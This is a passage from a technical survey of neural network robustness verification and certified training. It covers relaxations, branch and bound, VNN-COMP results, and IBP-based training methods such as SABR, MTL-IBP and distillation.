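For the ordinary network at ε = 0.03, the best linear program certifies ten percentage points more than the fast bound, but this is still 45 points below the accuracy under attack. The exact solver certifies 17 points more than the best linear program. The network in the last row was trained with bounds of the same kind, and all its figures lie within five points of one another. The barrier is therefore a serious problem for some networks and nearly irrelevant for others. Salman and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and note that even a loose bound can work well for training.

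The bound in the example is loose because the relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately. It lets a₂ take its largest permitted value while a₁ takes its smallest, although both depend on the same x. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. Its relaxation uses the individual inputs to a neuron, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. The paper reports a fast algorithm that outperforms the best possible triangle-based one. This would not help in the example, because each ReLU there has only one input.

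### Semidefinite programs

Semidefinite relaxation links neurons through products of their values. A ReLU with input z has output a exactly when a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The last condition contains products, which make the problem non-convex. The relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new unknown and collects these unknowns in a matrix. If the unknowns were actual products, the matrix would have rank one. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), which is a convex condition.

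The matrix has a row for every neuron, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the network's size. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes semidefinite certificates as generally the strongest among convex relaxations and the hardest to scale. In one of its MNIST experiments, a semidefinite verifier took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the images, while a linear one certified 14%. Together they certified 36%. An attack showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust. The semidefinite verifier's solver often failed to converge, which is partly why it missed images that the linear one certified.

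A semidefinite bound can be looser than a linear programming bound even when the solver solves the relaxation exactly. In the two-ReLU example, with the input interval written as x² ≤ 1, the basic semidefinite relaxation gives a lower bound of about 0.19, compared with the linear program's 0.25, because its quadratic conditions do not imply the upper line of the triangle. Adding that line as a constraint raises the bound to at least 0.25.

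### Constraining several neurons at once

Raising the input of a ReLU by 0.5 can raise its output by at most 0.5. The two outputs in the example therefore always satisfy

a₂ ≤ a₁ + 0.5.

The linear program's false solution, with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.75, violates this inequality. Adding the inequality to the program gives 1 + a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0.5, and 0.5 is the true minimum. A cutting plane is an inequality like this one, which holds for every real behaviour of the network but excludes false solutions. Since this one involves the outputs of two ReLUs, it belongs to the multi-neuron relaxations. Useful inequalities are hard to find in a large network because there are so many possible ones. The methods GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, both part of α,β-CROWN, search for them automatically.

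*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. With the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations, every convex piecewise linear function of one variable has such a network. With multi-neuron relaxations, every piecewise linear function of one variable has one, and a single layer is enough. But with the triangle relaxation, even a function as simple as the maximum of two inputs has no such network.

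Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that multi-neuron relaxations can also fail to give exact bounds. In their counterexample, the first layer maps a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂). The possible pairs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at every possible pair. But any convex region containing both spike tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. Even a relaxation that uses the tightest convex region for each layer, considering all its neurons together, therefore returns a lower bound of at most 0.

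The error can be arbitrarily large, and the same limit applies to relaxations that span any fixed number of layers. Mao and colleagues give two ways to restore exactness. The first is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network without changing the function it computes. This works for multi-neuron relaxations but not for any single-neuron relaxation. The second is to split the input region into convex pieces and bound each separately, which takes fewer pieces with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones.

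### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers also divide the problem into pieces, but only where the bounds are too loose. Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU and considers two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier bounds the margin in both cases, discards any case with a positive bound, and splits the others again. It stops when no cases are left, which proves robustness, or when it finds an adversarial example. The search must end because a linear program gives the exact minimum margin once every ReLU has a fixed sign, but n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

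In the example, splitting on the second ReLU divides the interval at x = −0.5. To the left, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is 1 + ReLU(x), which is at least 1. To the right, it outputs x + 0.5, so the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x, and bounding ReLU(x) from below by a line of slope 1 gives a bound of 0.5. A single split therefore gives an overall bound of 0.5, the true minimum. The extra precision would matter if the constant in the margin were 0.7 instead of 1, because the best single-neuron bound would then be −0.05. Proving the true minimum of 0.2 would take a split or a cutting plane.

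A split on a hidden neuron also restricts the inputs, usually to an awkwardly shaped part of the ball. The method β-CROWN builds this restriction into the backward pass. Suppose that the verifier splits on the first ReLU instead and takes the case x ≤ 0, where that ReLU outputs 0. With the old upper line for the second ReLU, the bound is 0.25 − 0.75x. Its minimum over the whole interval is −0.5, at x = 1, a point that does not belong to this case. For any β ≥ 0, the term βx is never positive when x ≤ 0, so adding it keeps the bound valid:

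m(x) ≥ 0.25 + (β − 0.75)x.

At β = 0.75 the bound rises to 0.25 over the whole interval. β-CROWN finds such values by gradient ascent, just as α-CROWN finds slopes. Recomputing the second ReLU's range for x ≤ 0 would raise the bound further, to 0.5.

A verifier can also split the input region. IBP alone proves the example robust if it checks five equal intervals separately. Splitting inputs works well when a network has only a few of them, but halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

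Mixed-integer programming hands the case distinctions to a general-purpose solver. Each unstable ReLU receives a switch δ that must equal 0 or 1. For the second ReLU in the example, the solver works with a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x + 0.5 and

a₂ ≤ 1.5δ and a₂ ≤ x + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − δ).

The output is zero when δ = 0 and x + 0.5 when δ = 1. If the solver lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints again describe the triangle, and the false solution at x = 0 corresponds to δ = 0.5. The solver then branches on δ. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses this formulation after tightening the neurons' ranges with α-CROWN.

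Other complete verifiers combine these techniques differently. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) compares eight of them. BaBSB quickly bounds the cases that each possible split would create and takes the most promising split. BaDNB, part of the OVAL framework, solves a dual form of the problem in parallel on graphics processors. MN-BaB adds multi-neuron constraints to bound propagation. No single verifier dominated, and the differences between them were large. Five verifiers that run on ordinary processors solved 1,913 of 2,500 MNIST problems between them, but only 42 of these were solved by all five.

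### The same function in an easier network

All of these bounds depend on how a network computes its output, as well as on what it computes. The margin in the example can also be written as

m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5)).

This network also has two ReLUs and gives the same value as the original at every x, but its ReLUs are applied one after the other. IBP bounds the inner ReLU's output between 0 and 1.5, the outer ReLU's input between −1 and 0.5, and the margin between 0.5 and 1. These bounds are exact. IBP, the method that needs the least computation, failed on the original network but succeeds on this one without optimisation or splitting.

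Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, does the reverse by rewriting a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the function stays the same. One of the benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition came from Relusplitter. A simple verifier without branching solved 43% of the problems in that benchmark, while the two leading tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

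The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run each tool on rented machines of equal cost and set a time limit for every problem. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 problems.

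α,β-CROWN won in 2026 and solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Its developers say that they produced it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries a PGD attack, then CROWN and then α-CROWN, solved 1,551, or 46%. Many of the problems therefore needed neither branching nor cutting planes. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven of the benchmarks.

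| Networks | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image network, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
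| Convolutional networks with certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Exact verification has become much faster on the aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues (first row). Some of the original checks took days or never finished, but three tools now solve every one within a time limit of about two minutes. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, so worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how difficult problems of this size are.

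The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller, and their problems allow every pixel to change by 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of the 200. Transformers also contain non-linear operations that are harder to enclose than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs independent confirmation, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would be unlikely to be detected. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

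Timeouts remain common even on networks trained to be certified. For the benchmark in the sixth row, Kaulen had first run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%. The highest share was 14.33%, for a widened CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 with a certified accuracy of 60.28%. The narrower version had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided. The wider network could still be the more robust of the two if most of the undecided images are robust. The competition's 60 problems over-represent the slow cases, and SuperSimple proved none of them.

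### Networks trained without certification in mind

The image networks that verifiers handle best were trained in ways that made them easier to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks in the table, for example, were trained with CROWN bounds. Ordinary training does nothing to keep ReLUs stable or bounds tight. This hardly matters at a very small radius, because few ReLU inputs can change sign and the network is almost linear over the ball. As the radius grows, more ReLUs become unstable, and each unstable ReLU loosens the relaxation and may double the number of cases in an exact search.

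Verifiers can therefore do well on such networks when the perturbations are tiny. In a competition benchmark on indoor scenes, three tools solved 99 of 100 problems about camera movements. The permitted movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than the shake of a hand-held camera.

At larger radii, a missing certificate often means that the network is not robust. On the traffic-sign networks, which were designed for accuracy in small devices, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any. König tested 25 ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, taken from earlier verification research, on 100 images each at ε = 0.012, or about 3/255. Three GPU-based verifiers found violations for 2,262 of the 2,500 problems and proofs for 102. A better verifier could have certified at most the remaining 136, about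 5%. The same three tools proved 2,180 of 2,500 problems on MNIST, where digits stand out from their background and a change of 0.012 is small.

Adversarial training removes many of these counterexamples but does not prove that the network is robust. In a table from Salman and colleagues, the adversarially trained MNIST network kept 84% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, but an exact solver with an hour per problem could certify only 66%. The gap was far wider for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network in *CTBENCH*, whose certified accuracy was close to zero. A faster verifier would narrow the gap. So would a network with tighter bounds, which is why certified training includes the bounds in the loss.

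## Training networks with bounds in the loss

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss in the perturbation set, whereas adversarial training minimises only a lower bound. The upper bound comes from the methods of the previous section, usually IBP, so training can lower it partly by making the network easier to verify.

### The verified loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, depends on the logits only through the margins of the true class y over the other classes. At an input x′, write d_k for f_y(x′) − f_k(x′). The loss is

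L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−d_k)), summed over every class k other than y.

It is close to zero when the true class leads by a wide margin, and it rises when any margin shrinks. Suppose that IBP gives a lower bound b_k on each margin over the whole perturbation set. Then d_k is at least b_k at every x′ in the set, so exp(−d_k) is at most exp(−b_k), and no permitted perturbation can push the loss above the verified loss,

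L_ver = ln(1 + Σ exp(−b_k)).

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* states that this substitution requires a loss that rises with the logits of the wrong classes and stays the same when every logit changes by the same amount. L_ver usually exceeds the true worst-case loss, partly because the IBP bounds are loose and partly because each b_k covers the worst point for its own class, while an attacker must choose one point for all classes.

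With only two classes, the two-ReLU margin from the previous section has a true minimum of 0.5, which corresponds to a worst-case loss of ln(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.47. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which gives a verified loss of 0.97. The rewritten network computes the same function, but IBP bounds its margin exactly, so its verified loss is 0.47. Training can therefore lower the verified loss without changing any prediction, by moving to weights that compute the same function with tighter bounds.

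A verified loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 proves robustness, because the exponentials then sum to less than 1, so every b_k must be positive.

For a classifier with a single linear layer, IBP is exact, and each b_k equals the clean margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights that determine that margin. Minimising the verified loss then resembles ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, and the penalty is strongest for inputs with small margins. In a deeper network, the penalty applies to products of absolute weights across layers and can be severe.

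### The recipe, from first weights to final check

The software that computes gradients for other losses can also compute them for the IBP bounds. But training on L_ver at full ε from the start tends to fail, because an untrained network's bounds are far too wide. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) calculate how much too wide they are for a two-layer linear network with random Gaussian weights. With 500 hidden neurons, the expected radius of IBP's output box is about 18 times that of the smallest correct box, and the ratio grows exponentially with depth.

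Training therefore starts from weights drawn with a small variance, which Shi and colleagues proposed so that the boxes keep a roughly constant size from layer to layer. This prevents the bounds from exploding but does not make them more precise. Mao and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, rescaling the weights changes IBP's radius and the exact radius by the same factor. The standard network for these experiments, a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN7, also has batch normalisation before every ReLU, which rescales a neuron's inputs using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. This keeps a better balance between active and inactive neurons.

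Training then starts with a warm-up of a few epochs (passes through the training data) on the ordinary clean loss. Next comes the ramp-up, in which ε grows from 0 to its final value. At ε = 0 the verified loss equals the clean loss, so the ramp-up changes the objective gradually. According to Kaulen and colleagues, most recent papers increase ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. The first IBP experiments needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs, and the methods of Shi and colleagues shortened this considerably. After the ramp-up, training continues at the final ε while the learning rate (the size of each weight update) drops in two steps. Setting the final ε larger than the radius in the requirement can raise certified accuracy.

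Two additional terms usually enter the loss. One penalises the absolute values of the weights, to reduce overfitting. The other, also from Shi and colleagues, limits the growth of the bounds and stops too many neurons from becoming inactive. Many programs also keep some weight on the clean loss:

κ · L + (1 − κ) · L_ver.

In the original method, κ falls from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up. Later researchers often dropped this transition as unnecessary. But Kaulen and colleagues found that κ was among the most influential settings for plain IBP training, and that the best networks were often trained with larger values than before.

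The last step is to run a complete verifier on the trained network. The verified loss already gives IBP certificates for some images, but the verifier can certify more, and researchers report its result as the certified accuracy.

While building *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found two subtle errors in batch normalisation that recur in published code. Some code split batches that were too large for memory and took the mean and variance from each piece instead of from the whole batch. Other code used running averages for the attack and the verified loss but the current batch's statistics for the clean loss, so it computed the two losses on slightly different networks. To avoid both errors, *CTBENCH* computes the statistics once for the whole batch and uses them for the attack and both losses.

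### Why looser bounds often train better

CROWN-IBP tests the expectation that tighter bounds produce better networks, using a moderate amount of computation. It computes the ranges of the hidden neurons with IBP and makes a backward CROWN pass only for the final margins. During the ramp-up, it gradually replaces the CROWN-IBP bounds with plain IBP bounds. A later variant bounds the loss directly instead of each margin, which divides the computation by roughly the number of classes.

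On CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* reports a higher certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP than for IBP at ε = 2/255 (57.11% versus 55.99%), but a lower one at 8/255 (32.59% versus 35.28%). Methods that use even tighter relaxations have generally done worse than IBP.

Jovanović and colleagues, whose analysis *CTBENCH* cites, attribute this paradox to the shape of the loss. With tighter relaxations, the loss can be discontinuous in the weights, and it can be so sensitive to them that a small update changes it a lot.

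The two-ReLU network also shows how a discontinuity arises. The input of its first ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, exactly where CROWN's area rule switches the lower line's slope between 0 and 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump between −0.5 and 0, and the verified loss between 0.97 and 0.69. A gradient describes only how the loss changes on one side of the jump, so gradient descent cannot take the jump into account. IBP involves no such switch, and its bounds change continuously with the weights.

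The loosest bound is not always best. After more thorough tuning, Kaulen and colleagues obtained 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255 with CROWN-IBP, about five percentage points more than with IBP. The best settings at that radius kept substantial weight on the CROWN-IBP bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, good results required almost pure IBP by the end. This difference fits the argument above, because a larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable, and only unstable ReLUs require a choice of slope.

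### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

IBP's bounds are loose on ordinary networks, and they would be a poor guide for training if they stayed that loose. Mao and colleagues measured how the bounds change using a ratio called tightness, which is the radius of the smallest box containing the network's true outputs divided by the radius of IBP's box. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and 0.001 means that its box is a thousand times too wide. For ReLU networks, they approximated tightness by its value for very small perturbations. On a small MNIST network, this approximation differed from the exact value by less than 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05.

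For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact radius is |W₂W₁|ε and IBP's radius is |W₂||W₁|ε. The two are equal only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them through the hidden neurons have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. If a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights meets this condition, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in W₂W₁ can be chosen freely. Such a network cannot, for example, compute both the sum and the difference of two inputs, because three positive signs force the fourth to be positive.

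The following table gives tightness and percentage accuracies for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT runs attacks inside relaxations of the hidden layers and doesn't use IBP. IBP-R adds a light IBP penalty to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP to small boxes, as explained below.

| Training | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | not reported |
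| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. IBP training makes the bounds nearly exact, but at 2/255 its clean accuracy is 18 points lower than PGD's. Certified accuracy at 2/255 is highest at a tightness of 0.033, where IBP's boxes are 30 times too wide, because a complete verifier can compensate for loose bounds. At 8/255, the methods with high tightness have higher certified accuracy. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences in the table mean little.

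IBP training also reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, which make branch and bound slow. In *CTBENCH*, an MNIST network trained with IBP at ε = 0.1 had about a third as many unstable ReLUs as one trained with a strong adversarial method.

Tightness also helps explain which network shapes work. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and found that certified accuracy on the training set peaked at 7 layers, although deeper networks should have been able to fit the data better. Extra width kept helping, with diminishing returns. However, their table shows that doubling the width with IBP at 8/255 lowered certified accuracy slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they say that wider networks improved it in every setting. Kaulen and colleagues also found that wide networks did well overall, though some of the best compromises between clean and certified accuracy came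 from the standard width or from a five-layer network. They limited the verifier to 300 seconds per image in that comparison, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

### What interval analysis cannot do

Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable. According to Mao and colleagues, Mirman and colleagues proved that IBP cannot precisely capture functions with points of non-invertibility. For example, the function |x| turns at zero, and the obvious network for it computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When x lies between −r and r, the output is at most r, but IBP gives an upper limit of 2r, however small r is, because it adds the maximums of the two ReLUs even though they cannot both occur at the same x.

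More encouragingly, Baader and colleagues proved that IBP-certifiable ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The two results are compatible because an approximation may contain a small error. For certification, this error matters only where the margin is small.

Baader's theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it has a practical size or that training will find it. Wang and colleagues proved that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. But IBP training minimizes a loose upper bound, so its global optimum may not be the most accurate robust network. The limits on IBP do not apply to the verifier that checks the finished network, because the verifier can split cases and use tighter relaxations.

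### Mixing an attack with a bound

A training method can therefore rely less on IBP and leave more of the proof to the verifier. The most successful recent methods do this by combining IBP with an adversarial attack.

Müller and colleagues introduced SABR, which applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation set. For each training image, SABR runs a PGD attack to find a point with a high loss. It places a box of radius λε around that point, where λ is between 0 and 1, and shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set. IBP then propagates only this box, and training minimises the resulting loss. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the box after every ReLU by a constant factor.

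In the two-ReLU example, ε is 1. Suppose the attack stops at x = 0.5 and λ is 0.2, so the small box runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The first ReLU outputs at least 0.3 and the second at most 1.2, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 1 + 0.3 − 1.2 = 0.1. The loss is 0.64, between the 0.47 from the attack alone and the 0.97 from full IBP.

SABR's loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because it covers only a small part of the perturbation set. The certificates are still just as reliable, because the verifier computes its own bounds over the whole set after training, and those bounds are valid however the network was trained.

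The fraction λ controls how strongly SABR constrains the network. As Mao and colleagues lowered λ on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, both clean and certified accuracy improved until λ reached 0.4. They also found that tightness depends mainly on λε, the size of the box that IBP propagates, and much less on ε.

TAPS splits the network instead of the input region. IBP propagates the whole perturbation set through the first part, which gives a box of possible values at the split. A PGD attack then searches this box for the values that maximize the second part's loss. The box contains values that no input in the perturbation set can produce, so the first step overestimates the worst-case loss. The attack may miss the worst point in the box, so the second step can underestimate the loss, and the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack on the margin over each wrong class, because a certificate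 has to cover all of them. The variant STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole perturbation set.

MTL-IBP is simpler. It computes the loss at an attacked point, L_PGD, and the verified loss from IBP, L_IBP, and minimises a weighted average:

L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP.

MTL-IBP is adversarial training when α = 0 and IBP training when α = 1. A close relative, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss. In the two-ReLU example with α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.97 ≈ 0.52. CC-IBP averages the margins 0.5 and −0.5 with the same weights to get 0.4, for a loss of 0.51. De Palma and colleagues, who proposed both methods, call a loss expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously from the attack's lower bound to the verifier's upper bound. SABR is also expressive, with λ as the parameter.

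MTL-IBP and SABR depend on a powerful verifier for their high certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the settings from earlier publications and checked them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound. Certified accuracy was 53.21% for IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. The published figures after complete verification are 63.24% for MTL-IBP and 62.84% for SABR. The network with the highest certified accuracy in a research paper may therefore be the wrong choice for a system that has time for only a quick check of each input.

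### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have better clean accuracy than certified ones, and two papers from 2026 use them as teachers. In this technique, called distillation, a student network learns to imitate some of what an already trained teacher network computes on the training images. In both papers, the teacher and the student have the same architecture.

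*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, from February, has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last linear layer. Its main method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP. For each feature, it averages the student's value at an attacked input with the lower and upper IBP limits, using the same weight α as in the loss. It then compares the two resulting limits with the teacher's value t_i on the clean image and penalises the larger squared distance:

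Σ max( (lower_i − t_i)², (upper_i − t_i)² ).

A small α keeps both limits near the student's value under attack, and a large α makes the penalty cover almost everything that IBP allows.

Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at radius ε = 2/255, CC-Dist raised mean clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at ε = 1/255, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the statistical uncertainty. Similar penalties for SABR and MTL-IBP brought no clear improvement at that radius.

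The students learned from teachers that a verifier could barely certify. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, one teacher had a certified accuracy of 1.2% and its student 64.4%. The TinyImageNet teacher reached 17.4%, however, so adversarially trained networks are not always this hard to certify. *CTBENCH* reports a near-zero figure for a similar network, but that figure is based on only ten images. If the true rate were 17.4%, a verifier would certify none of ten random images about 15% of the time.

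*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June, has the student imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. Its method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image ) + α · L_IBP,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Apart from the teacher's probabilities, which replace the true label in the first term, this is the same structure as MTL-IBP. A true label pushes the student to widen its margin without limit, whereas the teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives cat a probability of 0.6 and dog 0.3, the first term is smallest when the student's margin between them is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

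The student must be trained on attacked images to be robust. In an experiment without IBP, a student that matched the teacher only on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 89.89% clean accuracy but 30.72% under AutoAttack at 2/255. Students that matched the teacher on attacked images reached 73.62% under the same attack, slightly more than the teacher.

AD-CERT reached 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 64.41% and 78.82% for MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*. On TinyImageNet it reached 28.19% certified and 40.06% clean accuracy, compared with 27.73% and 35.97%. The AD-CERT paper also claims an advantage of up to 5.40 points in certified accuracy over imitating features, as CC-Dist does. This comparison uses a CC-Dist network retrained with AD-CERT's teacher and settings, which reached only 59.80%. The original CC-Dist network reached 64.60%, less than half a point below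 AD-CERT's main result. Most of the 5.40 points therefore probably come from the settings or the teacher, and the paper acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the gap.

### Equal tuning and the claimed gains

The same doubt applies to much of the field, because researchers usually tune their own method carefully and copy their competitors' results from earlier papers. *CTBENCH* implements the main methods in one codebase, tunes each systematically and checks them all with the same verifier. Almost every method improved on its published results, and the older ones often gained the most.

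Equal tuning changed some rankings. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, SABR's published certified accuracy (93.40%) was higher than IBP's (93.10%), but with equal tuning IBP reached 93.80% and SABR 93.68%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP moved ahead of TAPS, and its gap to the best method, MTL-IBP, shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points. The newer methods kept a large lead at 2/255.

*CTBENCH* also found that the methods fail on many of the same images. Six networks trained with different methods for MNIST at 0.3 all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures had been independent, they would have had almost none in common.

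Even with equal tuning, comparing one network per method can mislead, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method, they ran three searches of 100 training runs. Each search used the results so far to choose the next settings, and estimated certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers. They then ran α,β-CROWN only on the networks on the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

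The table compares clean and certified accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column lists, for each front, one network that certifies at least as many images as the *CTBENCH* network.

| Method | Earlier publications | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
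| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |

CROWN-IBP improved most, gaining almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy over its results in *CTBENCH*. These columns differ in more than tuning, since *CTBENCH* also used a different verifier and the variant of CROWN-IBP that takes less compute by bounding the loss directly.

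At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, SABR produced the networks with the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP those with the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed little. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled since the first IBP methods.

Better settings improved results on TinyImageNet more than most new methods have. SABR's clean accuracy rose from 30.58% in *CTBENCH* to 42.10%, and its certified accuracy rose from 20.96% to 27.42%. MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy without a teacher. Its certified accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points higher than AD-CERT's, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The comparison did not include distillation, and it is still unknown how much a teacher adds to a well-tuned method.

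All these figures are probably too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every front from the test-set searches was strictly better than the corresponding front from the repeated searches. The smaller training set may explain some of that difference, but accuracy on new images is still likely to be lower than the published tables suggest.

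Fewer than 300 training runs may be enough. Kaulen and colleagues also tried 20 values of α for MTL-IBP while keeping the other published settings fixed. The resulting front was close to that of the full search, though slightly worse at 2/255. On CIFAR-10, cutting the verifier's limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged and reduced the total time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227.

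### Signs that training has failed

Clean accuracy falls in certified training, so the builder has to distinguish a normal drop from a collapse. In *CTBENCH*, the CNN7 network reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, 67.49% with IBP at 2/255 and 48.51% with IBP at 8/255. In a complete collapse, the network gives every image the same label, which makes it perfectly robust and easy to certify, but right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. A verified loss that settles near ln 10 ≈ 2.30 suggests a collapse, because cross-entropy equals that value when all ten logits are equal. More weight on the clean loss, a smaller λ or a smaller α can help.

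Problems often begin while ε is being ramped up. If the verified loss jumps whenever ε grows and does not recover, ε is probably growing too fast or the initial weights are too large. IBP training also tends to deactivate neurons, and *CTBENCH* notes that inactive neurons are hard to reactivate, so continuing to train at the final ε may not help. The best ramp-up length varies. In the searches by Kaulen and colleagues, SABR did better with a longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10 and a shorter one on TinyImageNet.

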